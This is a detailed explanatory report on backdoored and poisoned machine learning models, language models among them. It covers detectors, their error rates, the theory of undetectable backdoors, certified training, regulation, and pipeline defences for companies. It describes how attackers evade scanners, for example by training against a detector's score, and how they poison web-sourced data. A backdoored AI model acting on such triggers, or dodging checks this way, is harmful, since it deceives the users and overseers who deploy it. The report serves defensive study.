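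Trigger inversion failed on heavily trained models because they responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, which left the search no gradient to follow. After light training, the search could follow a gradient to the trigger, but the model's error on the trigger was still about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so the trigger did not look convincing even if the search found it. Meta Classifier failed on heavily trained models because their parameters had moved far from those of its reference models.

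An attacker may therefore be able to evade a detector without a sophisticated method, or even by accident. Yan and colleagues suggest that adding heavily and lightly trained models to the reference set might help. Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model of about 125 million parameters, which they trained to sort text into two classes. The results are a reason to vary the training when testing detectors on larger, text-generating models, but they don't show how far detection would fall for those models.

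### Reading the trigger from the parameters

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) presents a way to recover part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the original base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it.

Fine-tuning changes each block of parameters by some amount ΔW. If it taught the model to watch for a certain token, ΔW should have an unusually large effect on that token. The method therefore takes xₖ, the base model's internal representation of token k, and calculates

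**σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖** and **z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)**

The first number is the size of the effect. The second shows the effect relative to the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for the same token across the clean models. This comparison is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

The method repeats this for several early layers and returns the token with the highest z. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An engineer could then try phrases containing that word. Khilar settled on the procedure before creating the final test triggers. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were versions of SmolLM2 and GPT-2 with about 360 million parameters each.

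Khilar reports the method's failures in unusual detail. The method assumes that the trigger leaves its clearest trace in the early layers. When the trace was deeper and the attacker had disguised the early layers, the method recovered nothing from 16 models. When the attacker trained directly against the method's score, it recovered neither of two triggers, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. All the poisoned models had learned the same artificial question-answering task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples.

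The method can also produce false alarms. It flagged two of six clean models because they had trained more slowly than the models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms without losing any of the backdoored models in that test.

### Downloaded adapters

A company may download only an adapter, the small file of extra parameters that LoRA fine-tuning produces, and attach it to a base model it already has. Adapters are convenient to scan because they contain just the changes from the base model.

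Khilar reviews detectors that separate clean from poisoned adapters with an AUC of 1.00. One of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a 2026 study by Lelle in which the AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5B models to 0.65 on 7B models. A threshold chosen for one size did not work for another, so a company can't assume that a good result on a small model will hold on the model it uses.

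Security companies have also started to work on this. In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), CrowdStrike announced a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Because CrowdStrike is a vendor describing its own method, a prospective customer should ask for the method's false alarm rate and for results on adapters that CrowdStrike did not make, attached to base models the same size as the customer's.

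### How the test models compare with models in use

| Method | Size of test models | What the company needs | Backdoors it is designed to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 6B to 70B (open-weight models) | Output probabilities | Fixed reply |
| Haystack | 270M to 14B | Model file | Fixed trigger in memorised poison |
| Activation matching | 7B to 9B | Model file and a clean related model | Trigger with a meaning |
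| Sparse autoencoder features | 1B and 8B | Model file and the known trigger | Known trigger |
| Weight reading | Up to 0.5B | Base model and clean fine-tuned versions | Trigger phrase with a trace in early layers |

A trillion-parameter model is about 14 times as large as the largest model in BAIT's tests, 70 times as large as the largest in Haystack's, and 2,000 times as large as any in Khilar's. Many companies run much smaller models for narrow tasks. If a company's model has 7B or 14B parameters, the first three methods have at least been tried on models of about that size.

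Results at smaller sizes show no consistent trend. Haystack's detection rate went up and down as models grew, while adapter detection fell sharply between 1.5B and 7B parameters. BAIT's detection was perfect from 27B to 70B, but the test included only 12 backdoored models, all with the same type of backdoor and a fixed reply.

For a model of moderate size, running both BAIT and Haystack makes sense, because an attacker who varies the reply may still use a fixed trigger, and one who uses a topic as the trigger may still want a fixed reply. A backdoor with a topic trigger and a varied reply could escape both. Activation matching might find it, but Haselhorst and colleagues have not tested that method on models with more than 9 billion parameters or on models that reason at length before answering.

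## What does an alarm or a clean scan prove?

Neither an alarm nor a clean result from one of these scanners is enough to tell whether a model has a backdoor. How much either result proves depends on the scanner's error rates and on how common backdoors are among the models a company might have downloaded.

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector has a detection rate of 87.8% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Scanning a million models would then give these results:

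| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 878 | 9,990 | 10,868 |
| No alarm | 122 | 989,010 | 989,132 |

Only 878 of the 10,868 alarms, about 8%, are correct. The detector rarely flags a clean model, but clean models are so much more common that false alarms outnumber true ones by about eleven to one. Of the models that pass, 122 have a backdoor, or about 1 in 8,100.

In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

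**πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)**

and the risk that remains after a clean scan is

**π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))**

With the same detector, the answers change greatly with π:

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right | Risk after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 1 in 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 81,000 |

About half of TrojAI's test models had backdoors, so an alarm there was strong evidence. The same alarm about a model from a public repository could be weak evidence if few models there have backdoors, and nobody knows how many do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the parameters of a released model. Few backdoors would become public anyway, so this hardly helps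 to estimate how common they are.

An alarm that is only 8% likely to be right can justify action, because it means a backdoor is about eighty times as likely as it seemed before the scan. If an equally good model is available elsewhere, the company loses little by switching. If it has spent months building on the flagged model, it will want more evidence. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, a company that scanned 200 models a year would get about two false alarms annually and catch a real backdoor about once in six years, so its staff could easily get used to dismissing alarms.

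If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 8% would rise to 88%, assuming the two detectors' errors were independent. The errors of TrojAI's detectors were often correlated.

### How much a small test can show

The 87.8% comes from the Haystack scanner, which caught 36 of 41 backdoored language models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Luck plays a large part in a test of this size. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

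**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed rate (36/41), n is the number of models (41), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 75% to 95%. The risk after a clean scan would be about 1 in 3,900 if the true rate were 75%, and about 1 in 19,000 if it were 95%.

The false alarm rate is much less certain. If the true rate is f, the chance of no alarms on 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³, which is still 5% when f is 20.6%. The test therefore can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 20%, and the 1% used above was an assumption. Only about one alarm in 230 would be correct if the rate were 20%, compared with nearly half if it were 0.1%. The risk after a clean scan depends much less on this rate, and would rise only from 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 6,600 if the rate went from 1% to 20%.

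Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formulas treat the test models as independent samples of the models a company might download. Most of the backdoored models had learned the same reply to the same trigger, so the test was closer to one experiment repeated with different models.

### When the attack differs from the tests

The figure of 1 in 8,100 also depends on real attackers using backdoors like those in the test. If half of them used a kind the scanner cannot recognise, such as one triggered by a topic, it would flag those models no more often than clean ones. The scanner would then miss 556 of the 1,000 backdoored models in a million, and the risk after a clean scan would be about 1 in 1,800. If every attacker used such a backdoor, a clean scan would leave the risk unchanged at 1 in 1,000.

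Attackers may deliberately design backdoors that the scanner misses. Someone who can run the scanner can test a backdoored model before publishing it and keep adjusting it until it passes. Testing the scanner on more of the old backdoors would narrow the statistical interval around its detection rate but wouldn't reduce this risk.

### Natural backdoors

Some false alarms may come from natural backdoors rather than random mistakes. These are trigger-like weaknesses that clean models learn from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues mostly call them "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them. TrojAI's analysts looked for them in several ways.

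The analysts started with clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds and 1–3% in the other three, or 126 of 1,730 (7.3%) overall. This shows that a second detector would often have repeated the first one's mistake. The 7.3% does not measure how common natural backdoors are, because the analysts chose the models for the detectors' mistakes and did not confirm that each one had a weakness.

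The analysts then compared these models with random groups of clean models from the same round. In some rounds, the flagged models had received more training to resist adversarial examples. In one round of sentiment classifiers, half of the flagged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of eleven available. The models may have learned exploitable shortcuts from these reviews, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on them.

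A more direct test used traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022. For both clean and backdoored models, the analysts searched for patches that would make a model misread a sign. A large background patch, 48 pixels across in a 256-pixel image, worked on nearly every model, apparently because the classifier treated it as the main sign. The more relevant patches covered 5–15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. With those cases removed, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time.

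Reese and colleagues conclude from this test that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the detectors' scores, but elsewhere in their report they write that such weaknesses often caused false alarms. The choice of round may explain the conflict. Only one of that round's 108 clean models set off false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors, so there were hardly any shared false alarms to explain. We can infer little from this result about the sentiment classifiers, where 36 of 252 clean models set off shared false alarms.

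Natural weaknesses need not involve patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could build a pitch on a base so that the model would label satellite photographs of the base as a school. To look for such weaknesses, the analysts trained a classifier on satellite images and checked whether its error rate within one category depended on something irrelevant, such as the time of day. They scored each difference by

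**z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))**

where p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of n and n′ images, and p\* is the error rate in both groups together. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed sharply from the rate at other times, with a z of −14.3, far beyond what chance would produce. The cause is less clear. The method assumes that the hour is unrelated to the image's other features, but satellites may photograph different places at different times.

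TrojAI has no comparable figures for language models. Its study of "natural trojans" in language models examined models with planted backdoors, so it does not show how often an ordinary language model has a natural one. The study found that the backdoored models paid unusual attention to their trigger words, and the researchers hoped that later work would apply the same analysis to natural cases.

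### Is flagging one an error or a service?

Whether a scanner is wrong to flag a natural backdoor depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, the alarm is an error and could lead the company to accuse an honest supplier. If it wants to know whether an outsider could make the model fail, the same alarm is useful. Anyone can search an open-weight model's parameters for a natural trigger.

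But a detector that flagged every exploitable weakness would flag nearly every model, as the large background patches show. A company therefore has to decide how small a patch must be, and how often it must work, for the weakness to matter. A patch that works 40% of the time may be unimportant in a photo-sorting app but serious in a system where an attacker can keep trying.

The success rate can also suggest whether a trigger was planted or natural, since the planted triggers in the traffic-sign round were more reliable. This evidence is imperfect, because an attacker can settle for a weaker backdoor. Evidence of tampering gives the company a reason to check everything else from that supplier. A natural weakness may instead call for more varied training data, and a replacement model trained on the same data could well have the same weakness.

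### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better detectors might reduce all these errors, but any detector has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

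They call a backdoor undetectable if no program that runs in a practical amount of time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They prove that such backdoors exist in two settings:

| | Signature backdoor | Rigged random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the defender may inspect | The model's answers to any inputs | All parameters, the training data and the random numbers used |
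| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Can someone who sees a triggered input make others? | No | Yes |

Digital signatures rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The first backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. Testing the model on billions of inputs would not activate it, because finding an input that does would amount to forging a signature. An engineer who read the model's parameters might still notice the part that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

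The second backdoor withstands full inspection. It applies to networks whose first-layer parameters are random numbers that training never changes. The contractor follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws those numbers from a rigged source. Detecting the rigged numbers would require solving lattice problems (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. A version for another common type of one-hidden-layer network rests on a different assumption.

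Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no detector can be guaranteed to recognise every backdoor in every model, unless standard cryptographic assumptions are false. Their statement that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad for a defender who can read the parameters, because the proof for that case covers only networks with one hidden layer. They left open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers could survive the training of modern networks, which have many layers, usually all trained.

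Goldwasser and colleagues' result also does not show that ordinary attacks are hard to detect, because their contractor controls the training process, which a labeller or website owner does not. They expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable, and cite the spectral signatures method. Qi and colleagues later showed that this method can miss most of the poison in an adaptive attack, but that does not prove that every other method would fail.

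*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports part of that expectation. It considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model could not have learned it either, and the backdoor would not work.

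Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. This is reassuring in principle, but the defender needs examples already marked as triggered or not, and a company scanning a new download has none. The proof also covers only recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it excludes attacks that tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret.

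### Certified training by partition and vote

If detection has no general guarantee, a company can look for a guarantee that poison will not change the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one for small triggers, which comes from averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. If the trigger is much smaller than the noise, the original and triggered inputs get nearly the same answer. An attacker who knows how much noise the company adds can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise eventually makes the model less accurate.

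Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the amount of poison instead of the size of the trigger. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into k separate parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's own contents, so adding one example never moves another.
2. Train one classifier on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance.
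3. Give each new input to all k classifiers and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, so it can change at most one classifier's vote. Suppose 50 classifiers classify a sign, and 34 vote "stop", 12 vote "speed limit" and 4 vote for other labels. At worst, one poisoned example turns a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which reduces the lead of 22 votes by two. "Stop" still wins by 24 to 22 after ten such changes, but an eleventh ties the vote at 23.

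In general, if the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer cannot change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

**⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋**

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to another part.

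This argument holds whatever the poison looks like, so it covers clean-label attacks and adaptive attackers. The company can also calculate the margin from data that is already poisoned, because if that data differs from the clean version by no more than the limit, training on the clean version would have given the same answer.

The same reasoning applies to an input with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that protection against backdoors requires the trigger to fail when the training data is clean. If classifiers trained on clean data have a natural backdoor that responds to the same trigger, the vote preserves their mistake.

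The limits that Levine and Feizi could guarantee were small except on the simplest images. The table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee:

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
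| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Undefined | 44.5% |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger lead in the vote, but each classifier then learns from fewer images and makes more mistakes. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier had about 50 training images, and the vote was wrong on more than half of the test images.

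Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training set. Qi and colleagues planted backdoors in the same dataset with 150 images, and Tran and colleagues used at least 250. The guarantee is a worst-case limit, so 150 poisoned images would not necessarily defeat the vote. If they were spread evenly over 50 parts, each part of about 1,000 images would contain three, and the theorem doesn't establish whether three are enough to change that part's vote.

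The method would need many more classifiers to cover attacks of that size. With k classifiers, the lead can never exceed k votes, so the method can tolerate at most k/2 changes. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 added examples therefore takes at least 500 classifiers, even if they all agree. For the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in language models, this would mean training at least 500 language models on separate parts of the data and running all of them for every answer.

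*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee of partition and vote by giving each example to several classifiers in a planned pattern. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests limited room for further gains of this kind. According to the conjecture, if accurate classification needs at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Partition and vote already comes close to that limit when it uses the most data-efficient learning method, so large improvements would have to come from classifiers that need fewer examples.

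To defend against an attacker who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi first had their classifiers learn general image features from all of CIFAR-10 without labels. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, the vote tolerated 392 changed labels at a clean accuracy of 89.0%. That guarantee would suit a company that trusts its images but not the people who label them.

Starting from a downloaded base model would also reduce the number of examples each classifier needs, but it would undermine the guarantee. If all the classifiers started from the same backdoored base, the backdoor could affect every vote. The calculated limit would not include this risk, because it covers only changes to the company's own training data.

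## What do laws and standards ask for, and what protects a pipeline besides detection?

Certified training doesn't cover a backdoor already in the base model, and no scanner is guaranteed to find one. A company that builds on downloaded models therefore needs protections that still work when detection fails. The EU's AI Act and guidance from US agencies both mention data poisoning, but neither sets a minimum detection rate.

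### The EU's AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as credit scoring and the safety components of medical devices. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means tampering with pretrained components, so the duty covers downloaded base models.

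This duty requires providers to take measures, but it sets no test that a system must pass. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which leaves much to the provider's judgement. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but that figure would normally be accuracy on clean inputs. The provider of the backdoored stop-sign network, for example, could truthfully have declared 89.3%.

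The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date never has to comply unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

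The same regulation moved industrial machinery to a list of products that the high-risk rules do not govern directly, which already included cars. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### The standard that could supply a test

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that they had published only one such standard, on quality management, as of October 2026.

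In May, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft for Article 15, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment. It has separate sections on preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning and model poisoning, and it promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The sections on poisoning resistance testing and acceptance criteria are each under a page long, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for image classifiers, malware filters and language models.

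The draft defines detection as a measure "intended to identify" an attack. By that definition, a filter that catches 3% of the poisoned data counts as detection, so only the acceptance criteria could require a better one. Providers may also substitute another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify this in their documentation. The introduction states that the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

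### What the guidance admits about detection

NIST describes its guidelines on attacks against machine learning as voluntary. They classify attacks and defences but set no threshold for a detector. NIST warns that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult", and that most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers. It cites an experiment in which spectral signatures and activation clustering were ineffective against clean-label poisoning of malware classifiers, a setting much closer to industrial use than CIFAR-10.

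*AI Data Security* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It creates no duty, since CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance calls filtering malicious training data "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. It does ask model suppliers for evidence, such as test results, that their filters work, but it doesn't specify how good the results should be.

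Two pieces of NSA's advice fit backdoors poorly. NSA suggests distinguishing attacks from ordinary changes in the data by how fast the change happens, since an attack is more likely to change inputs or performance abruptly and dramatically. But a working backdoor barely changes performance until its trigger appears, and even then it may affect only a few inputs. NSA also recommends adding clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. The later experiment with 250 poisoned documents suggests that this may not work.

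The European standards institute ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning among the risks the standard addresses. Following the ETSI standard does not yet create a presumption of compliance with Article 15, because it is not the harmonised standard on quality management.

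### Hashes and signatures

Some protections don't require anyone to recognise poisoned data. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It works well against attackers who buy lapsed web domains and replace the images there. NSA estimates that buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one large collection. If the publisher lists a hash beside each web address, users can discard every image that no longer matches its hash, however subtle the change.

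The hash check also discards files with harmless changes, such as a picture that its owner has resized. And it accepts any poison that was there when the publisher calculated the hash. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its pages twice a month at predictable times. An attacker could edit pages just before they are copied, leaving volunteers no time to correct them, and the published copy would still match its hash. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Copying pages in random order or holding back recent edits for review would make the attack harder, though reviewers can miss a subtle edit.

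A digital signature also shows who released a file. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature. This stops an impostor from swapping a model on its way to the user but, like a checksum, doesn't show that the model is clean. A thief who stole an honest publisher's key could also use it to sign a backdoored model.

NSA also recommends that buyers require suppliers of data and models to provide a formal certificate that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that had never looked for compromised data could honestly sign this, so a certificate is more informative if it lists the checks the supplier ran.

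### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each example came from and everything that happened to it afterwards. NSA recommends a signed database that lets people add entries but not secretly rewrite old ones. Whoever changes the data signs the new version, and even a permanently cropped image gets its own entry. Before each training run, the company verifies the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails.

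Such a record would distinguish an honest photographer from an attacker. It would also show which labels a resentful employee had entered, but it would not mark them as wrong.

NIST describes a poisoning attack on the machine learning detectors that some factories use to spot attacks on their control systems. The factories regularly retrain these detectors on readings from the plant, because normal readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to treat those signals as normal, so that it misses the real attack later. Every reading could have a valid signature and a complete history, which would prove that it came from the sensor's data feed and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it described the plant correctly.

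### Limiting what one source can supply

A company can also limit how much any one source contributes. Suppose an attacker needs P poisoned examples in the training set and the company accepts at most c examples from each website. NSA suggests a further rule for web data: keep an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. If each pair must appear on q sites, the attacker needs at least

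**Pq / c**

websites (and never fewer than q). For 250 poisoned pairs, a limit of ten per site and a requirement of five sites, that is 125 websites. With the limit alone, 25 would do.

These rules make poisoning harder without examining the data for poison, but one person can register many domains, and innocent people help the attacker if they repost a poisoned picture. The second rule also removes genuine images that appear in only one place, which may be the rare examples a company needs.

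Source limits could make partition and vote more useful too. That method normally divides the data by the content of each example, so one supplier's poison can reach many classifiers. If the company put everything from a supplier into the same part, that supplier could change only one vote, no matter how many examples it poisoned. In the earlier example, where "stop" led by 34 votes to 12, the answer would still be "stop" even if ten suppliers were dishonest. The company would need many suppliers and a reliable record of who they are, and accuracy would fall if each classifier learned its own suppliers' quirks.

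The NSA recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. This reasoning holds only if the models learned from different data, since models trained on the same poisoned dataset could easily share the backdoor.

Waiting before training on new data also helps protect a pipeline. In the real incidents that NIST lists, attackers poisoned systems that developers kept updating with new data. A delay gives people time to notice a sudden flood of similar submissions, but it also makes the model slower to learn about new malware or spam.

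### Checking files and restricting the model

Scanning a model file for executable code addresses password-stealing attacks. A company can go further by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which store numbers and no code, so that opening a file cannot run anything hidden in it. NIST accepts that scanning helps with some supply chain risks but thinks poisoned models require new methods.

NIST also recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that harmful output does less damage. For example, a backdoored coding agent like those of Syros and colleagues could be given a disposable copy of the project, with no passwords and no internet connection. It could still issue its harmful command when it reads the trigger, but it couldn't reach the user's own files or send anything out.

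This protection works for any trigger, including one that no scanner could find. It fails when the model's output is itself harmful. An agent that writes insecure code needs no special permission to do damage, because somebody else will put the code into the product. A sign classifier has no permissions to remove, though the car could check the classifier's output against a map before accelerating. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, and a company that wants one to install software and answer email will have to give up some of that protection.

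### Keeping data for an investigation

If a company detects that a backdoor has activated in use, it can try to trace the attack back to the training examples responsible, using a technique NIST describes called poison forensics. The company can then remove those examples, retrain the model, and check everything else from the same source.

This requires the company to have kept the training data, the exact version of the model and the input that set off the backdoor. The company also has to notice the attack, so this protection usually helps only after some damage. It does little for a downloaded base model, because the supplier keeps the training data. Old records can also leak, and the NSA accepts that companies may need to delete material that is no longer relevant.

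### Layers with a shared blind spot

None of these protections is enough alone. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that organisations should combine careful data sourcing, checks on where models come from, filtering of live inputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also recommend that a dedicated team or certification body attack models before they are deployed in critical systems.

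The case for layers is strongest when they fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But suppose 5% of attacks have some property that defeats every layer. Each layer can still have a miss rate of 10%, yet slightly more than 5% of attacks now get through, about fifty times as many. TrojAI's own detectors often made the same mistakes, and different kinds of protection can also share a weakness:

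| Protection | Attacker buys a lapsed web domain | Labeller poisons the data | Supplier publishes backdoored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check | Stops it, if the hash is older than the swap | No effect | No effect |
| Signature | Stops it, if the owner signed the original | Shows who made the change | Shows who published the model |
| Limit per source | Reduces the poison | Reduces the poison | No effect |
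| Scan for executable code | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Restricted permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Retained training data | Helps to trace it | Helps to trace it | Little help |

The last column shows what the checks miss. A model could pass the hash, signature and file checks and still be backdoored, because the first two depend on the supplier being honest and the third detects only code. Filtering unusual inputs and monitoring for unusual behaviour would help against some triggers, but both could miss a backdoor that is triggered by an ordinary topic and produces plausible but insecure code. Restricted permissions don't depend on the supplier being honest or the attack looking unusual, so they are likely to help a company that already checks its downloads more than another check of the same kind would.

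## What should a company test before relying on a detector?

Published detection rates are measured on other people's models, so a company has to test a detector on its own models. It should also measure how easily someone could poison its pipeline.

Suppose a pump manufacturer buys castings from three suppliers, A, B and C. Each supplier photographs its castings before shipping them. The manufacturer fine-tunes a downloaded image model on 60,000 of these photographs, so that the model can sort castings into sound, scratched, porous and cracked. It then compresses the model to 8 bits and runs it on cameras above the assembly line. A dishonest supplier would profit if the model passed its cracked castings as sound whenever they carried a certain mark. (All the manufacturer's numbers below are invented.)

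### How much poison does it take?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, propose that companies test their own pipeline by poisoning copies of it. An engineer trains the model many times, with a different poisoning rate each time, and looks for the rate at which attack success climbs steeply, which they call the resistance point. A simple version is the poisoning rate at which attack success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. If a trigger works on 2% of images without poison and on 98% with plenty of it, the resistance point is the poisoning rate at which the trigger works on 50%.

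Nobody can test every possible backdoor, so the audit uses one that is unusually easy to learn. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of each image, paired with a randomly chosen label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that any realistic backdoor would need more poisoned data. Patches covering 2–10% of an image can fool an unpoisoned model, so an attacker willing to use such a large trigger would have no reason to tamper with the training data.

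The audit can still work if the company's data already contains real poison, because a model can learn several backdoors at once, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between them. They recommend first trying the pattern on a model trained without the added poison, in case the pattern already produces the chosen label.

One audit takes 27 training runs at poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three of the 50,000 images. More realistic backdoors needed more poisoned images, from 9 for a strong clean-label attack to 128 for a pattern that varied in size and position.

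The manufacturer runs the audit and finds that 30 poisoned photographs are enough. This helps it judge any filter for its training data. If an attacker plants P poisoned images and R are enough for the backdoor to work, the filter has to remove at least

**1 − R/P**

of them to leave no more than R. With R at 30, that means catching 90% of 300 poisoned images, or 99% of 3,000. The manufacturer should aim higher still, since at the resistance point the attack already works about half the time.

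### Making the model harder to poison

Companies routinely search for the training settings that give the best accuracy. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each update. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add resistance to poison as a second goal of this search:

1. Find settings that give good accuracy, unless the company already has them (99 training runs in their experiments).
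2. Audit the pipeline with those settings (27 runs).
3. Poison the data at twice the resistance point, and search for settings that keep accuracy high and attack success low (360 runs).
4. Repeat the audit with the new settings (27 runs).

If the company's software can pursue only one goal, the engineer can combine the two into a single score,

**αA − (1 − α)S**

where A is accuracy and S is the attack success rate. An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut attack success by 100 points should set α to 100/(100 + 3), or about 0.97.

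The table converts their resistance points into numbers of poisoned examples.

| Dataset | Training examples | Poison needed: usual settings | Poison needed: new settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | 60,000 | 21 | 72 | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| Faces, smiling or not | 162,770 | 50 | 197 | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3 | 16 | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 51 | 128 | 57.9% → 54.6% |
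| Pairs of sentences | 2,490 | 10 | 39 | 70.2% → 68.9% |

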